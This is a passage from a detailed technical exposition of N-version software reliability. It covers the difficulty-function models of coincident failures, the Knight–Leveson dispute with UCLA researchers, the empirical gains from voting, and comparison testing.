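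The vote does harm there because most versions fail on x₃ and x₄. To see how the number of versions matters, take a unit of 2*k* − 1 versions and add two more. The new versions can change the outcome only if the old ones had split as evenly as possible and both new ones side with the minority. Two new failures can overturn a bare correct majority, which happens with probability Cθᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ᵏ, where C stands for C(2*k* − 1, *k*). Two new correct outputs can rescue a unit that had just failed, with probability Cθᵏ(1 − θ)ᵏ⁺¹. The failure probability on this input therefore changes by

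C [θ(1 − θ)]ᵏ (2θ − 1).

This is negative if θ is below ½, zero at ½ and positive above ½. Extra versions make a correct vote more likely on inputs that most of the population handles correctly, and less likely on inputs on which most of it fails.

As N grows, the share of the versions that fail on x settles at θ(x), by the law of large numbers. If θ(x) is below ½, the probability of a failed vote falls to zero, and if it is above ½, the probability rises to one. At exactly ½ it stays at ½ for every odd N. Averaging over inputs gives the limit

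P_∞ = P(θ > ½) + ½ P(θ = ½).

Adding versions cannot remove the failures on inputs that more than half of the population gets wrong. In the five-input example, as the number of versions grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches 0.004 + 0.0045 = 0.0085, the combined probability of x₃ and x₄. If versions failed independently, it would approach zero for any *p* below ½.

When a population has both kinds of hard input, a particular number of versions can give the fewest expected failures. Suppose θ is 0.2 on 100 inputs in a million, 0.6 on another 100, and zero on the rest. The table gives the expected failures per million inputs.

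| Versions | Failures where θ = 0.2 | Failures where θ = 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 68.3 | 74.0 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first few extra versions remove more failures on the easier group than they add on the harder one. After five versions, few failures remain to be removed on the easier group, while failures on the harder group keep increasing. With 21 versions, the unit is worse than a single version.

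Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which a vote is, on average, no worse than a single version. For every band of difficulties above ½, inputs in the mirror-image band below ½ must be at least as common. For example, inputs with a difficulty around 0.4 must be at least as common as those around 0.6. The condition always holds if θ never exceeds ½. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the population in the table violates it and three versions still do slightly better than one.

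The practical importance of this limit depends on how often an input has θ above ½. Knight and Leveson's results show no sign of such inputs, since at most 8 of the 27 versions disagreed with the gold program on any one case. θ could exceed ½ if, for example, most teams followed an error in the specification.

### How many versions a target needs

Eckhardt and Lee had no measured difficulty functions. They assumed several distributions of θ and calculated the results, so their numbers show what could happen and do not estimate the reliability of real software.

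In the distribution they thought reasonable to expect, 98.98% of inputs cause no version to fail, and about half a percent cause 1% of versions to fail. Harder inputs are progressively rarer, and the hardest, one input in 100,000, cause 10% of versions to fail. A single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Using five versions reduces this rate by a factor of roughly 100, whereas independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Independence also predicts that five versions are enough to get below one failure in a billion inputs, but it takes 17.

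A small group of inputs accounts for most of this difference. Inputs with θ of 0.08 or more make up 7 in 100,000 inputs and cause about 3% of a single version's failures. They cause about three quarters of the failures when 17 versions vote, because adding versions to the vote reduces failures on easier inputs much faster.

More reliable versions do not necessarily remove the problem. In another of the assumed distributions, θ is 0.05 on one input in 100,000 and zero elsewhere. A single version then fails once in two million inputs, 400 times less often than before, but reaching the one-in-a-billion target still takes nine versions. Three would be more than enough if the versions failed independently. When Eckhardt and Lee shifted the distribution so that θ was as high as 0.15 on some inputs, the number needed rose to 21.

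The remaining cases include inputs on which θ is ½ or more. In one, the failure probability never falls below 5 in a million, however many versions vote. In another, it is lowest with seven versions and rises as more are added, though it stays below that of a single version. In a case that Eckhardt and Lee call perhaps highly unlikely, θ is 0.6 on some inputs and zero on the rest, so voting among any number of versions is worse than using one.

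### Two development methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the requirement that all versions come from the same population. A project can tell one team to use method A and another to use method B, and an input that is hard under one method may be easier under the other. There are then two difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B, with averages *p*_A and *p*_B. On a known input x, both versions fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaged over the inputs, this becomes

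P(both fail) = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easier than average there. With a single method, the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result.

For a small example, take two equally likely inputs on which the methods have opposite strengths.

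| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty under method A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difficulty under method B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Two A versions both fail | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| An A and a B version both fail | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two versions from method A fail together more often than that, and one from each method less often, because the covariance between the methods' difficulties is −0.01. If the difficulties were 0 and 0.4 under A, and 0.4 and 0 under B, a version from A and a version from B would never fail together, although each would still fail a fifth of the time.

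A second method can help even if the covariance is positive. Suppose method C has difficulties of 0.15 and 0.25 on the same inputs. An A version and a C version then fail together with probability 0.045, which is higher than under independence but lower than for two A versions. For two C versions the probability is lower still, at 0.0425, so a project that knows its methods well may do better without mixing them.

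A project that does not know θ_A and θ_B can still compare the pairs. The square of θ_A − θ_B is never negative, so 2θ_Aθ_B is never more than θ_A² + θ_B². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair. If there is no reason to expect either same-method pair to be better than the other, the mixed pair is the safer choice. Littlewood and Miller also considered systems that fail only if all their versions fail. With five versions and three methods, other things being equal, two versions from A, two from B and one from C are better than three from A and one from each of the others.

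These results do not hold for majority voting. Suppose every version from method A fails on inputs 1 and 2, every version from B on inputs 2 and 3, and every version from C on inputs 1 and 3. If the three inputs are equally likely, all three methods are equally reliable. A unit with three A versions fails on two inputs, but a unit with one version from each method fails on all three, because two of its versions fail on each input. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods for a three-version unit that relied only on conditions people could check in practice.

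### What counts as a different method

In this model, a method is the set of constraints on how a team works, such as its programming language, tools or way of testing. The model represents a method as a probability distribution over the versions a team could write. Two teams working under the same constraints use the same method, so their programs are two draws from one distribution, even if the programs turn out very different. Littlewood and Miller describe a method as a sequence of decisions and show that different decisions are likely to produce versions that behave differently.

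Changing the language or the tools helps only if it changes which inputs are hard. A new language would probably leave θ almost unchanged for the inputs that exposed the missing 180-degree case. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, found some extra benefit from pairing programs in different languages, but not much when the languages were C, C++ and Pascal.

The two universities in the Knight–Leveson experiment can serve as two methods, though not very different ones. According to *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014), the average Virginia version failed on 433 cases in a million and the average Irvine version on 837. If the versions failed independently, a pair with one version from each university would fail together on about 0.4 cases in a million, but the average was 10.9, and the covariance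 accounts for the remaining 10.5.

Negative covariance is possible in practice as well as in theory. Littlewood and colleagues report one case, which they call rather contrived, in data from another experiment, in which Knight and Ammann deliberately planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. If someone could justify it, the independence formula would give a safe, pessimistic estimate for a pair of versions.

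### When the teams are not fully separate

Both models assume that the versions are separate draws, which can be true even if the teams are very similar. If all programmers learned geometry from the same textbook, for instance, θ is higher on the inputs that the textbook explains badly, but the versions can still be separate draws. The assumption is false if a chance event during the project affects both teams.

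Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to cover events that affect both teams. Suppose there is an even chance that the project manager will send both teams a clarification about input x. Each version fails on x with probability 0.02 if the clarification goes out and 0.10 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.06. If the versions failed independently, both would fail on x with probability 0.06² = 0.0036. But the teams either both get the clarification or both miss it, so the probability is ½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.10² = 0.0052. The failures are therefore dependent even on a single known input. To account for this, the general formula adds the covariance that shared events cause on each input, averaged over all inputs, as a third term to *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

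If both teams work in the same way, the third term can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee's warning therefore applies even more strongly to teams that are not fully separate. Replacing a shared random choice with two separate ones, each with the same probabilities, also never makes a pair of versions less reliable on average. For example, a project that would have picked one compiler at random for both teams should instead pick one at random for each team separately.

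Projects still have reason to keep some communication. If the manager in the example always sent the clarification to both teams, both versions would fail on x with probability 0.02² = 0.0004, much less often than if each team had only an even chance of getting it. Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

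Shared events can also make versions fail together less often. A project could let one team choose its algorithm freely and then require the other to use a different one. The choices would no longer be independent, and Salako and Strigini note the hope that the teams' mistakes will then fall on different inputs.

### Averages and the versions actually built

The variance result concerns the average over all pairs of versions that teams might write, so a particular pair can behave quite differently, as versions A and B did in the earlier example of finding the largest number. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two versions may share no failures without contradicting the theorem, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased.

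The same algebra applies to two particular versions if we replace the difficulty functions with a record of each version's failures, using 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Littlewood and colleagues also divide the inputs into classes, such as a plant's modes of operation. The excess over independence then has two parts, one from classes that are harder than others for both versions and one from shared failures within each class.

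This division helps interpret tests of programs written by language models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* compares shared failures with a baseline in which every test is equally likely to cause a failure. Because tests differ in difficulty, the study analyses ordinary tests and edge cases separately. This removes the part of the excess over the baseline that comes from edge cases being harder, but not the part that comes from differences in difficulty within each group. By Eckhardt and Lee's account, such differences cause dependence, so the remaining excess still matters for a vote.

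Estimating θ(x) directly takes a large number of versions written for the same specification, and ordinary projects never have that many. For this reason, Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, call the model essentially conceptual. Programming contests later provided that many versions. van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, used both models to analyse 36,123 programs for one specification. In a wider study of contest programs, van der Meulen found that two reliable programs failed together about a hundred times less often than one failed alone, while unreliable programs failed almost independently.

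Part of that contrast may be arithmetic. Since θ is never more than 1, E[θ²] is never more than *p*, so coincident failures can be at most 1/*p* times as frequent as independence predicts. That limit is 2 at *p* = 0.5 and 1,000 at *p* = 0.001. Contest programs are also small and written by people who chose to take part, so the results may not carry over to industrial software.

The models also do not show how to extrapolate from one experiment to another project. Popov and colleagues note that mixed pairs in the Knight–Leveson experiment failed together 30 times as often as independence predicts, but only 1/64 as often as an average single version failed. Suppose a new project's versions are 100 times more reliable. A pair will then fail together about once in a billion inputs if the first ratio stays the same, or about once in ten million if the second does. The theory gives no reason to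 prefer either assumption.

Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, treated difficulty functions as vectors and calculated the best and worst average reliability a pair of programs could have, given partial knowledge such as the average failure probability under each method.

Even a correct average may not be the number a designer needs. Suppose one development method always produces a system that fails on one input in 10,000. Another method has a 90% chance of producing a system that never fails and a 10% chance of producing one that fails on one input in 1,000. The average failure probability is the same for both. But over a working life of 10,000 inputs, a system from the first method has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and a system from the second has about a 10% chance. Popov and colleagues therefore recommend considering the whole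 range of systems that a project might produce. The average is the right measure if each failure does the same amount of harm, but for a system that must never fail in its lifetime, the chance of no failures at all can matter more.

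## The dispute over the experiment and the measured gain from voting

Nearly all the published criticism of the Knight–Leveson experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the programs students wrote for the experiment were a poor example of N-version programming, and that versions written under a stricter procedure would not have failed together so often. They did not dispute the arithmetic. By January 1990, Knight and Leveson found the attacks "more frequent, more outrageous, and farther from the truth", and that month they replied, quoting each charge before answering it.

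### What UCLA meant by N-version programming

Avizienis gave his side of the dispute in a 1989 lecture, published in 1990. He sees N-version programming as a strict development process, of which writing the programs separately is only one part. When the coordinators find a new "fault leak", a route by which a mistake could pass from one team to another, they add an isolation rule against it. They keep every message so they can search for a leak if two versions later turn out to have related faults. The specification also sets points at which the system can repair a version that has gone wrong.

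Avizienis found no description of isolation rules in the 1986 paper, and he thought its specification lacked the essential features. He concluded that Knight and Leveson had measured only the quality of "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He also considered their numbers premature, because he thought the failure rates from such an exercise describe one process, one specification and one group of programmers, and nobody should extrapolate from them while the process is still changing. For the same reason, his group had given little weight to predicting reliability from its own five experiments.

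This is a reasonable warning against generalising, but UCLA had not measured how often its own versions failed together, so it could not show that its process made them fail independently. Knight and Leveson also found it odd that Avizienis thought the method could already be used in airliners when he considered it too early for numbers.

They replied that they had followed the procedure of the earlier UCLA experiments and UCLA's published definition. The 1977 definition, as quoted by Avizienis, requires only "the independent generation" of equivalent programs from one specification. However, Avizienis could fairly say that his group had never overlooked related faults. In 1980 he and two colleagues had published a model with a separate factor for failures that defeat the vote, and had shown that this factor strongly affects reliability.

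### Isolation, quality and testing

The charge that the programmers were poorly isolated from one another is the easiest to settle. Knight and Leveson point out that the 1986 paper describes their isolation rules, which were the same as UCLA's. A careless conversation in Irvine might explain a fault shared by two Irvine versions, but it cannot explain why Irvine versions failed together with Virginia ones.

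In his 1988 dissertation, *Architectural issues in fault-tolerant, secure computing systems*, Joseph criticized the quality of the versions. He objected that the experimenters had required no development standards and that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that letting the students choose their own methods did not mean they had none, and that the students had tested their programs before submitting them. The 200 cases were only a check, made while each program's author was still available, that the program was suitable for the experiment. Knight and Leveson agreed that the procedure was not good enough for life-critical software and said they had never claimed otherwise.

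The failure rates support their position on quality. Their average version failed on 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% for the average version in Kelly's experiment, although Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

Kelly attributed related faults to a lack of systematic testing. Knight and Leveson answered that every N-version experiment they knew of had found related faults, regardless of how the versions had been tested. They cited a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Testers may overlook the same cases as programmers.

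Other evidence is more favorable to the critics. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports 61 faults in 20 programs. Seven of these were similar faults in more than one program, and such faults affected as many as 14 programs. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing could easily have caught them. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

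After the 1990 reply, Lyu and a colleague ran an experiment on flight control software with much more thorough acceptance testing. Bishop reports about 0.5 faults per 1,000 lines after the first acceptance test and 0.05 after the second, compared with about 3 in the Knight–Leveson programs. After the second test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults. This is the best evidence that a disciplined process leaves fewer shared faults, but it doesn't show that the remaining failures are independent, because coincident failures require at least two faulty versions.

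### One small problem and a class of students

Avizienis and Lyu noted that the launch interceptor specification was 6 pages long and that one student had implemented it in 327 lines. They compared it with UCLA's latest experiment, in which six two-person teams wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner, each in a different programming language. The landing specification was 64 pages long, and the programs had at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both problems were small, since a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines.

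They also argued that UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed how the teams should do the work, including the algorithms for basic operations such as filters. The voter compared intermediate results as well as final ones, so the specification in effect determined which intermediate values every version had to calculate. To repair a failed version, the system gave it the internal values of the others, which works only if all versions store the same things. When extra variables in the code caused a disagreement, the UCLA researchers proposed a rule against such "underground variables". They admitted that they had overspecified part of the logic.

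Knight and Leveson concluded that the six designs were practically identical, and that comparing them would therefore reveal few shared faults. Their conclusion is hard to verify because, as they acknowledged, nobody had a precise definition of how different two programs are. Their claim that their own versions were very different was also an informal opinion.

Bishop gives a more specific reason why the launch interceptor might not be typical. A wrong intermediate result often has no effect on the output, because another part of the calculation hides it. Condition 1, for example, holds if any two consecutive points lie far enough apart, so a mistake about one pair does not affect the result if another pair meets the condition.

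Suppose that two versions each make an internal mistake on a fraction *e* of inputs, independently of each other, and that such mistakes affect the output only on a fraction P₀ of inputs, which are the same for both versions. Each version then fails at a rate of *e*P₀. If these failures were independent, both versions would fail together at a rate of *e*²P₀². The actual rate is *e*²P₀, which is 1/P₀ times as high. If one input in ten exposes such mistakes, coincident failures are ten times as frequent as they would be under independence.

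Bishop estimates that masking could multiply coincident failures by a factor of ten to a hundred in the launch interceptor problem, so the problem may be something of a worst case. Knight and Leveson observed a tenfold excess, which is at the lower end of this range. Masking occurs to some extent in all programs, so the independence assumption still fails, but there is reason to expect a different excess in other kinds of software.

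The critics also contrasted a class project with UCLA's experiment, which paid its programmers to work full time for 12 weeks in the summer. Knight and Leveson could not see why payment or two extra weeks would make similar mistakes less likely. They said the real weakness was that all these experiments used students. They suspected that professionals might make even more similar mistakes, because students' errors are probably more random, but they had no data to test this.

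That objection is still open. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) likened it to the criticism that psychologists draw conclusions about people in general from American undergraduates. Programmers from different cultures might make more varied mistakes, though Jones admits that they are hard to recruit.

### Whether different wrong answers count as a failure

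Joseph thought Knight and Leveson had counted too many system failures. A voter passes on a wrong result only if the versions' errors are similar, so he did not want to count cases in which most versions failed in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Otherwise, a program that stopped every time it ran would count as perfectly reliable. Their definition fits a system that has to keep producing answers, but not one that can shut down safely when its programs disagree.

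For the launch interceptor, the choice between comparing all 241 outputs as a block and voting on each one separately probably made little difference. Each output is either true or false, so two versions that get the same value wrong necessarily give the same wrong answer. Their errors can differ only if they affect different values, and voting on each value separately could then often still produce a correct majority for every value. After critics called the block comparison extreme, Knight and Leveson had the versions vote on each value separately and reported identical results.

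### Why a count of identical faults does not test independence

Kelly wrote in 1989 that independence can hold if teams follow best practice, and he cited the six-language experiment. Few of the faults found in it were shared. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Later testing found five more, including another identical pair, and code inspection found another six, all different. Bishop traces the two shared faults to an illegible passage and a failure to act on a change in the specification. UCLA then changed its procedure to prevent both problems.

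But a count of identical faults can mislead in either direction, as the cosine fault and the unrelated faults in the Knight–Leveson versions showed. A test of independence requires each version's failure rate and the number of inputs on which two or more versions fail. Knight and Leveson point out that the published papers on the six-language experiment include no failure rates and no test of independence.

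The number of inputs was also too small. Suppose each of the 15 pairs among UCLA's six versions failed together as often as the average Knight–Leveson pair, on 13 inputs in a million. The chance of even one coincident failure in 1,000 inputs would be less than one in five.

The next table compares five experiments, using figures Knight and Leveson collected for their reply. Chen's experiment used three programs that the researchers wrote themselves and four selected from a group of 16. Kelly's 18 versions came from three specifications, one in English and two in more formal notations.

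| Experiment | Versions | Faults per finished version | Inputs | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three-version units | Failures independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 7 | not reported | 32 | not reported | 0.10 | not tested |
| Kelly | 18 | not reported | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | not tested |
| UCLA, six languages | 6 | 1.8 | 1,000 | not reported | not reported | not tested |
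| NASA | 20 | not reported | 921,000 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | no |
| Knight–Leveson | 27 | 1.6 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | no |

None of the three experiments that the critics had run at UCLA tested independence. They also don't support Joseph's remark that UCLA had not found failure rates as high as those in the disputed experiment, since the rates UCLA published are much higher.

Kelly had also cited a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote reactor protection programs. Bishop, who took part in it, describes a later study that switched individual faults in these programs on and off. Some pairs of faults caused coincident failures far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. Two faults could not cause a coincident failure if one produced only wrong 1s and the other only wrong 0s, because at least one of the two programs was right on any given input.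 Most of the positively correlated pairs came from problems in the specification.

### NASA's twenty programs

Knight and his critic Kelly both took part in NASA's larger experiment. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues published the results in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of a program that calculates acceleration from redundant sensors. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled that of UCLA's six-language experiment, but the versions still did not fail independently.

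*Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation* describes a mistake that five of the versions shared. The sensors are mounted on four faces, and the program checks each pair of faces for consistency, for a total of six checks. A bad sensor can make the three checks involving its face fail. For some inputs, a check between two good faces also failed, so four checks failed at once.

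Teams at three universities assumed this would never happen. Two of the five versions then declared that the whole system had failed, while the other three could overlook the faulty face. The same misconception therefore led some pairs of versions to produce matching wrong outputs and other pairs to produce different wrong outputs.

Unrelated faults mattered here too. Bishop describes two in the code that looks for bad sensors. Both were likely to cause a wrong result when a sensor's status changed, so the versions would fail in the same bursts. Little masking can occur in this program, so masking cannot be the main reason for the dependence between failures.

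NASA's result counters the claim that other experiments had found otherwise. It also shows that dependence was not limited to the launch interceptor problem, although the NASA program was again fairly small and its programmers came from universities.

### What three versions gained

One can calculate the gain from voting from the failure counts of the 1986 experiment, though the experiment was not designed to measure it. On average, a pair of versions failed together on 13 cases in a million. A three-version unit contains three pairs, so their rates add up to 39 in a million. All three versions fail together on about 1.1 cases in a million, and the sum counts each of these cases three times instead of once, so one has to subtract 2.2. That leaves about 37 failures in a million cases, or 0.00004.

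A single version failed on 698 cases in a million. Voting removed about 95% of these failures, reducing the failure rate by a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on about 0.36 cases in a million and a three-version unit on about 1.1, so voting would have reduced the rate by a factor of more than 600.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, recalculated the averages without version 22, the worst version. The average failure rate of a single version fell by almost half, to 354 in a million, because version 22 had caused about half of all failures. The rate for three-version units fell only to 32 in a million, since the other two versions had usually outvoted version 22. Without version 22, the improvement from voting was therefore a factor of 11 rather than 19.

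In Kelly's experiment, three-version units failed on 20% of inputs and single versions on 27%. The versions' high failure rate limited the gain from voting more than the dependence between their failures did. Even if all versions had failed independently at the average rate, a unit would have failed on about 18% of inputs.

The gain from voting in NASA's experiment depends on the conditions. The researchers tested the versions in six states with different simulated sensor failures. The next table shows Littlewood and colleagues' figures for average failures per million inputs. It also shows the three-version figure expected if versions failed independently and all twenty had the same failure rate.

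| State | One version | Three-version unit | Improvement factor | Independent versions with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0,0 | 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| S0,1 | 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| S1,0 | 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| S1,1 | 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 122 |
| S2,0 | 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| S2,1 | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 2,460 |

In the four states with few failures, voting improved reliability by a factor of two to five, and units failed hundreds or thousands of times as often as they would have if the versions failed independently. The last column is calculated with equal failure rates for all versions, which may be why failures in the other two states look independent. If a few bad versions caused most of the failures there, independent versions would have done better than these figures.

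Estimates of the gain from voting vary widely. The rounded averages in the 1990 reply imply a factor of 30, and weighting the six states equally gives about 13. Bishop cites an unbiased estimate of only 4, which is close to the results in the states with few failures. The gain also varied greatly with which versions were combined. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of three-version units masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

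For Lyu's later flight control programs, Bishop gives an average improvement factor of 13 after the first acceptance test. The factor rises to about 58 when the voting system's ability to correct a faulty version is included. The UCLA process included this repair mechanism but the Knight–Leveson experiment did not, so the critics were right that testing simple voting alone does not measure everything the method can do.

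### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that a project with enough money for three programs should build three rather than spend it all on one. He reasoned that even if their failures are correlated, three ordinary versions used together are more reliable than the best single program that methods of the time could produce. He considered the extra cost worthwhile in the long run, especially where a failure is expensive.

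Suppose voting reduces the failure rate of ordinary versions by a factor of 19. A single program is then the better choice only if the extra money makes it fail less than one nineteenth as often as an ordinary version. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow with the reliability a project needs. That would happen only if the improvement factor rises as the versions become more reliable.

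Littlewood and colleagues tested that assumption on the two large experiments. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst Knight–Leveson versions one at a time. The factor fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, rose to 59 after ten and then fluctuated, an overall increase. In the NASA data, the factor tended to be lower in the states where the versions were more reliable. A simulation by Djambazov and Popov had also found that failures become more dependent as reliability grows.

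Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, since the NASA states, for instance, differ in the sensor failures they simulate and not in how well the teams worked. They still conclude that the factor can move in either direction, so Hatton had no grounds for expecting several versions always to be more cost-effective. To know whether three versions are worth their price, a project would have to measure the dependence between them and predict how it changes as the versions improve.

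A three-version unit drawn from all 27 Knight–Leveson versions fails on 37 cases in a million, while the 15 best versions individually fail on an average of 31. A program picked at random from those 15 would therefore, on average, have been slightly better than a vote among three picked from the whole group. But the ranking comes from a million test cases, and a project cannot simply decide to get a version from the better half.

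Bishop instead considers the probability of having no faults at all. If each version is fault-free with probability *q*, at least two of three versions are fault-free with probability *q*²(3 − 2*q*). At *q* = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so voting gains nothing by this measure. At *q* = 0.9 it is 0.972, and the chance of not having a fault-free majority is about a third of the chance that a single version is faulty. At *q* = 0.99 it is about one thirtieth. The calculation understates the benefit of voting by assuming that two faulty versions always defeat the vote, but overstates it by ignoring the improvement a single version could gain if the money for the other two were spent on it.

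Van der Meulen studied contest programs, with far more versions than the Knight–Leveson experiment. Pairing reliable contest programs gave a hundredfold gain, compared with a factor of 54 for pairs in the Knight–Leveson experiment. A majority vote among three programs gains less, because it can fail when any two of them fail together. Pairs of unreliable contest programs also gained less, because each program failed so often. In this range, the improvement factor rises with reliability, as Hatton expected.

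Van der Meulen lists diverse participants and high statistical power among the advantages of using contests. The disadvantages include participants who drop out, repeated submissions and a lack of experimental control. Nobody can enforce isolation rules in a contest, so shared failures could also come from copied ideas.

The money could also be spent on testing. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared voting with alternatives, Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis on this comparison, concluded that a vote among untested programs may improve reliability too little for systems where reliability matters, and that voting cannot replace testing. This contradicts the early hope that voting would make it safe to use versions without the usual verification. The study also found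 that most faults showed up under only one of the techniques, so a project that omits any of them will probably miss some faults.

### Why no experiment can show ultra-high reliability

In civil aviation, regulators want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why testing cannot establish such a rate. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight runs for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

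Repairing faults and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate is also too slow. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyse, five repairs reduced the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the program would need about 17 repairs to reach one failure in a billion hours, assuming it processes one input a minute. Finding the last fault would take 42 years, even if testers ran inputs 1,000 times faster than in service.

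Independence would avoid the problem, because engineers could multiply failure rates that are high enough to measure. Without it, they have to use

P(unit fails) = P(A and B fail) + P(A and C fail) + P(B and C fail) − 2P(all three fail).

The unit fails whenever any two versions fail together, so its failure rate cannot be lower than the rate at which any one pair fails together. To show that the unit fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to show that every pair fails together less often than that, which is as impractical as testing the whole unit.

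Even a century of testing without a coincident failure could mislead engineers. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has about a 92% chance of showing no coincident failure. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would estimate about 3 failures of the unit in 10 billion hours, when the true rate would be more than 300 times as high.

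This limits what either side could have proved. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their versions failed often enough to provide data. If Avizienis had found independent failures in programs of similar quality, the result would have held for those programs, but Butler and Finelli argue that it could have been applied to flight control software only by extrapolation. A model that allows for dependence would not help, because nobody could test its accuracy at the low failure rates required of flight control software either.

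Not every safety system needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues contrast flight control with systems that act only when a plant gets into a dangerous state, which often have relatively modest requirements. One example is the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For such systems, engineers may be able to run the finished versions together long enough to measure how often the voted unit fails, without assuming anything about independence.

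## Agreement between programs as a test of correctness

To measure how often a voted system fails, engineers must know which of its outputs are wrong. In comparison testing, they accept any output on which the versions agree and investigate only the disagreements. In an appendix to the 1987 NASA report on the launch interceptor programs, Knight and Susan Brilliant examined how many faults this method finds and how many it can never find.

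### Why builders of reactor and flight software used it

In comparison testing, a computer can generate inputs, run both versions and compare the results, so people have to look only when the results differ. Testers can therefore run far more cases than they could check by hand.

C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues tested a reactor protection system by comparing the results of two versions. Separate teams at Babcock and Wilcox and at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the versions. If their results agreed within a set numerical threshold, the testers assumed that both were correct. Otherwise they checked both programs against the original requirements. Gmeiner and Voges, who worked on another reactor protection system, ran the comparison only after all other checks were complete and still found 18 errors, about 14% of all those detected.

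The builders of the Airbus A310's slat and flap system skipped testing individual modules because the two versions "each provide for the other the most stringent test environments". The designers of Sperry's SP-300 flight control system worried about faults common to both versions, so they made comparison only one part of their testing. A later analysis of the project's problem reports found no common design or coding errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because two versions that fail identically don't disagree, and some other test has to expose the fault.

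Other ways of checking outputs are also imperfect. A flight simulator reveals a wrong output only if the output visibly disturbs the flight path. A hand calculation can contain mistakes, and Brilliant and Knight point out that it is in effect another version, so checking by hand amounts to a slow form of comparison testing.

The early projects could not show how many faults comparison misses. Some used no other method, so they had nothing to measure it against. Others ran it last, after other methods had removed faults that comparison might have missed.

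### Four kinds of failing input

When two versions each contain one fault, the inputs on which at least one of them fails fall into four classes. Versions A and B from the largest-number example illustrate all four. A starts its running maximum at zero, and B skips the last item. Suppose also that B returns 0 if no items remain.

| List | Correct output | A | B | What happened | What the tester sees |
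|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | both are right | agreement |
| −5, −12 | −5 | 0 | −5 | only A fails | disagreement |
| 3, 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | only B fails | disagreement |
| −12, −5 | −5 | 0 | −12 | both fail differently | disagreement |
| −7 | −7 | 0 | 0 | both fail identically | agreement |

Without an oracle, the tester cannot distinguish the list −7 from the list 8, 3, because the versions agree on both.

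Coincident failures do less harm in comparison testing than in voting. Voting gave no majority on the input −12, −5, but a tester who compares programs A and B on it sees that they disagree, investigates, and finds both faults.

### How long a fault stays hidden

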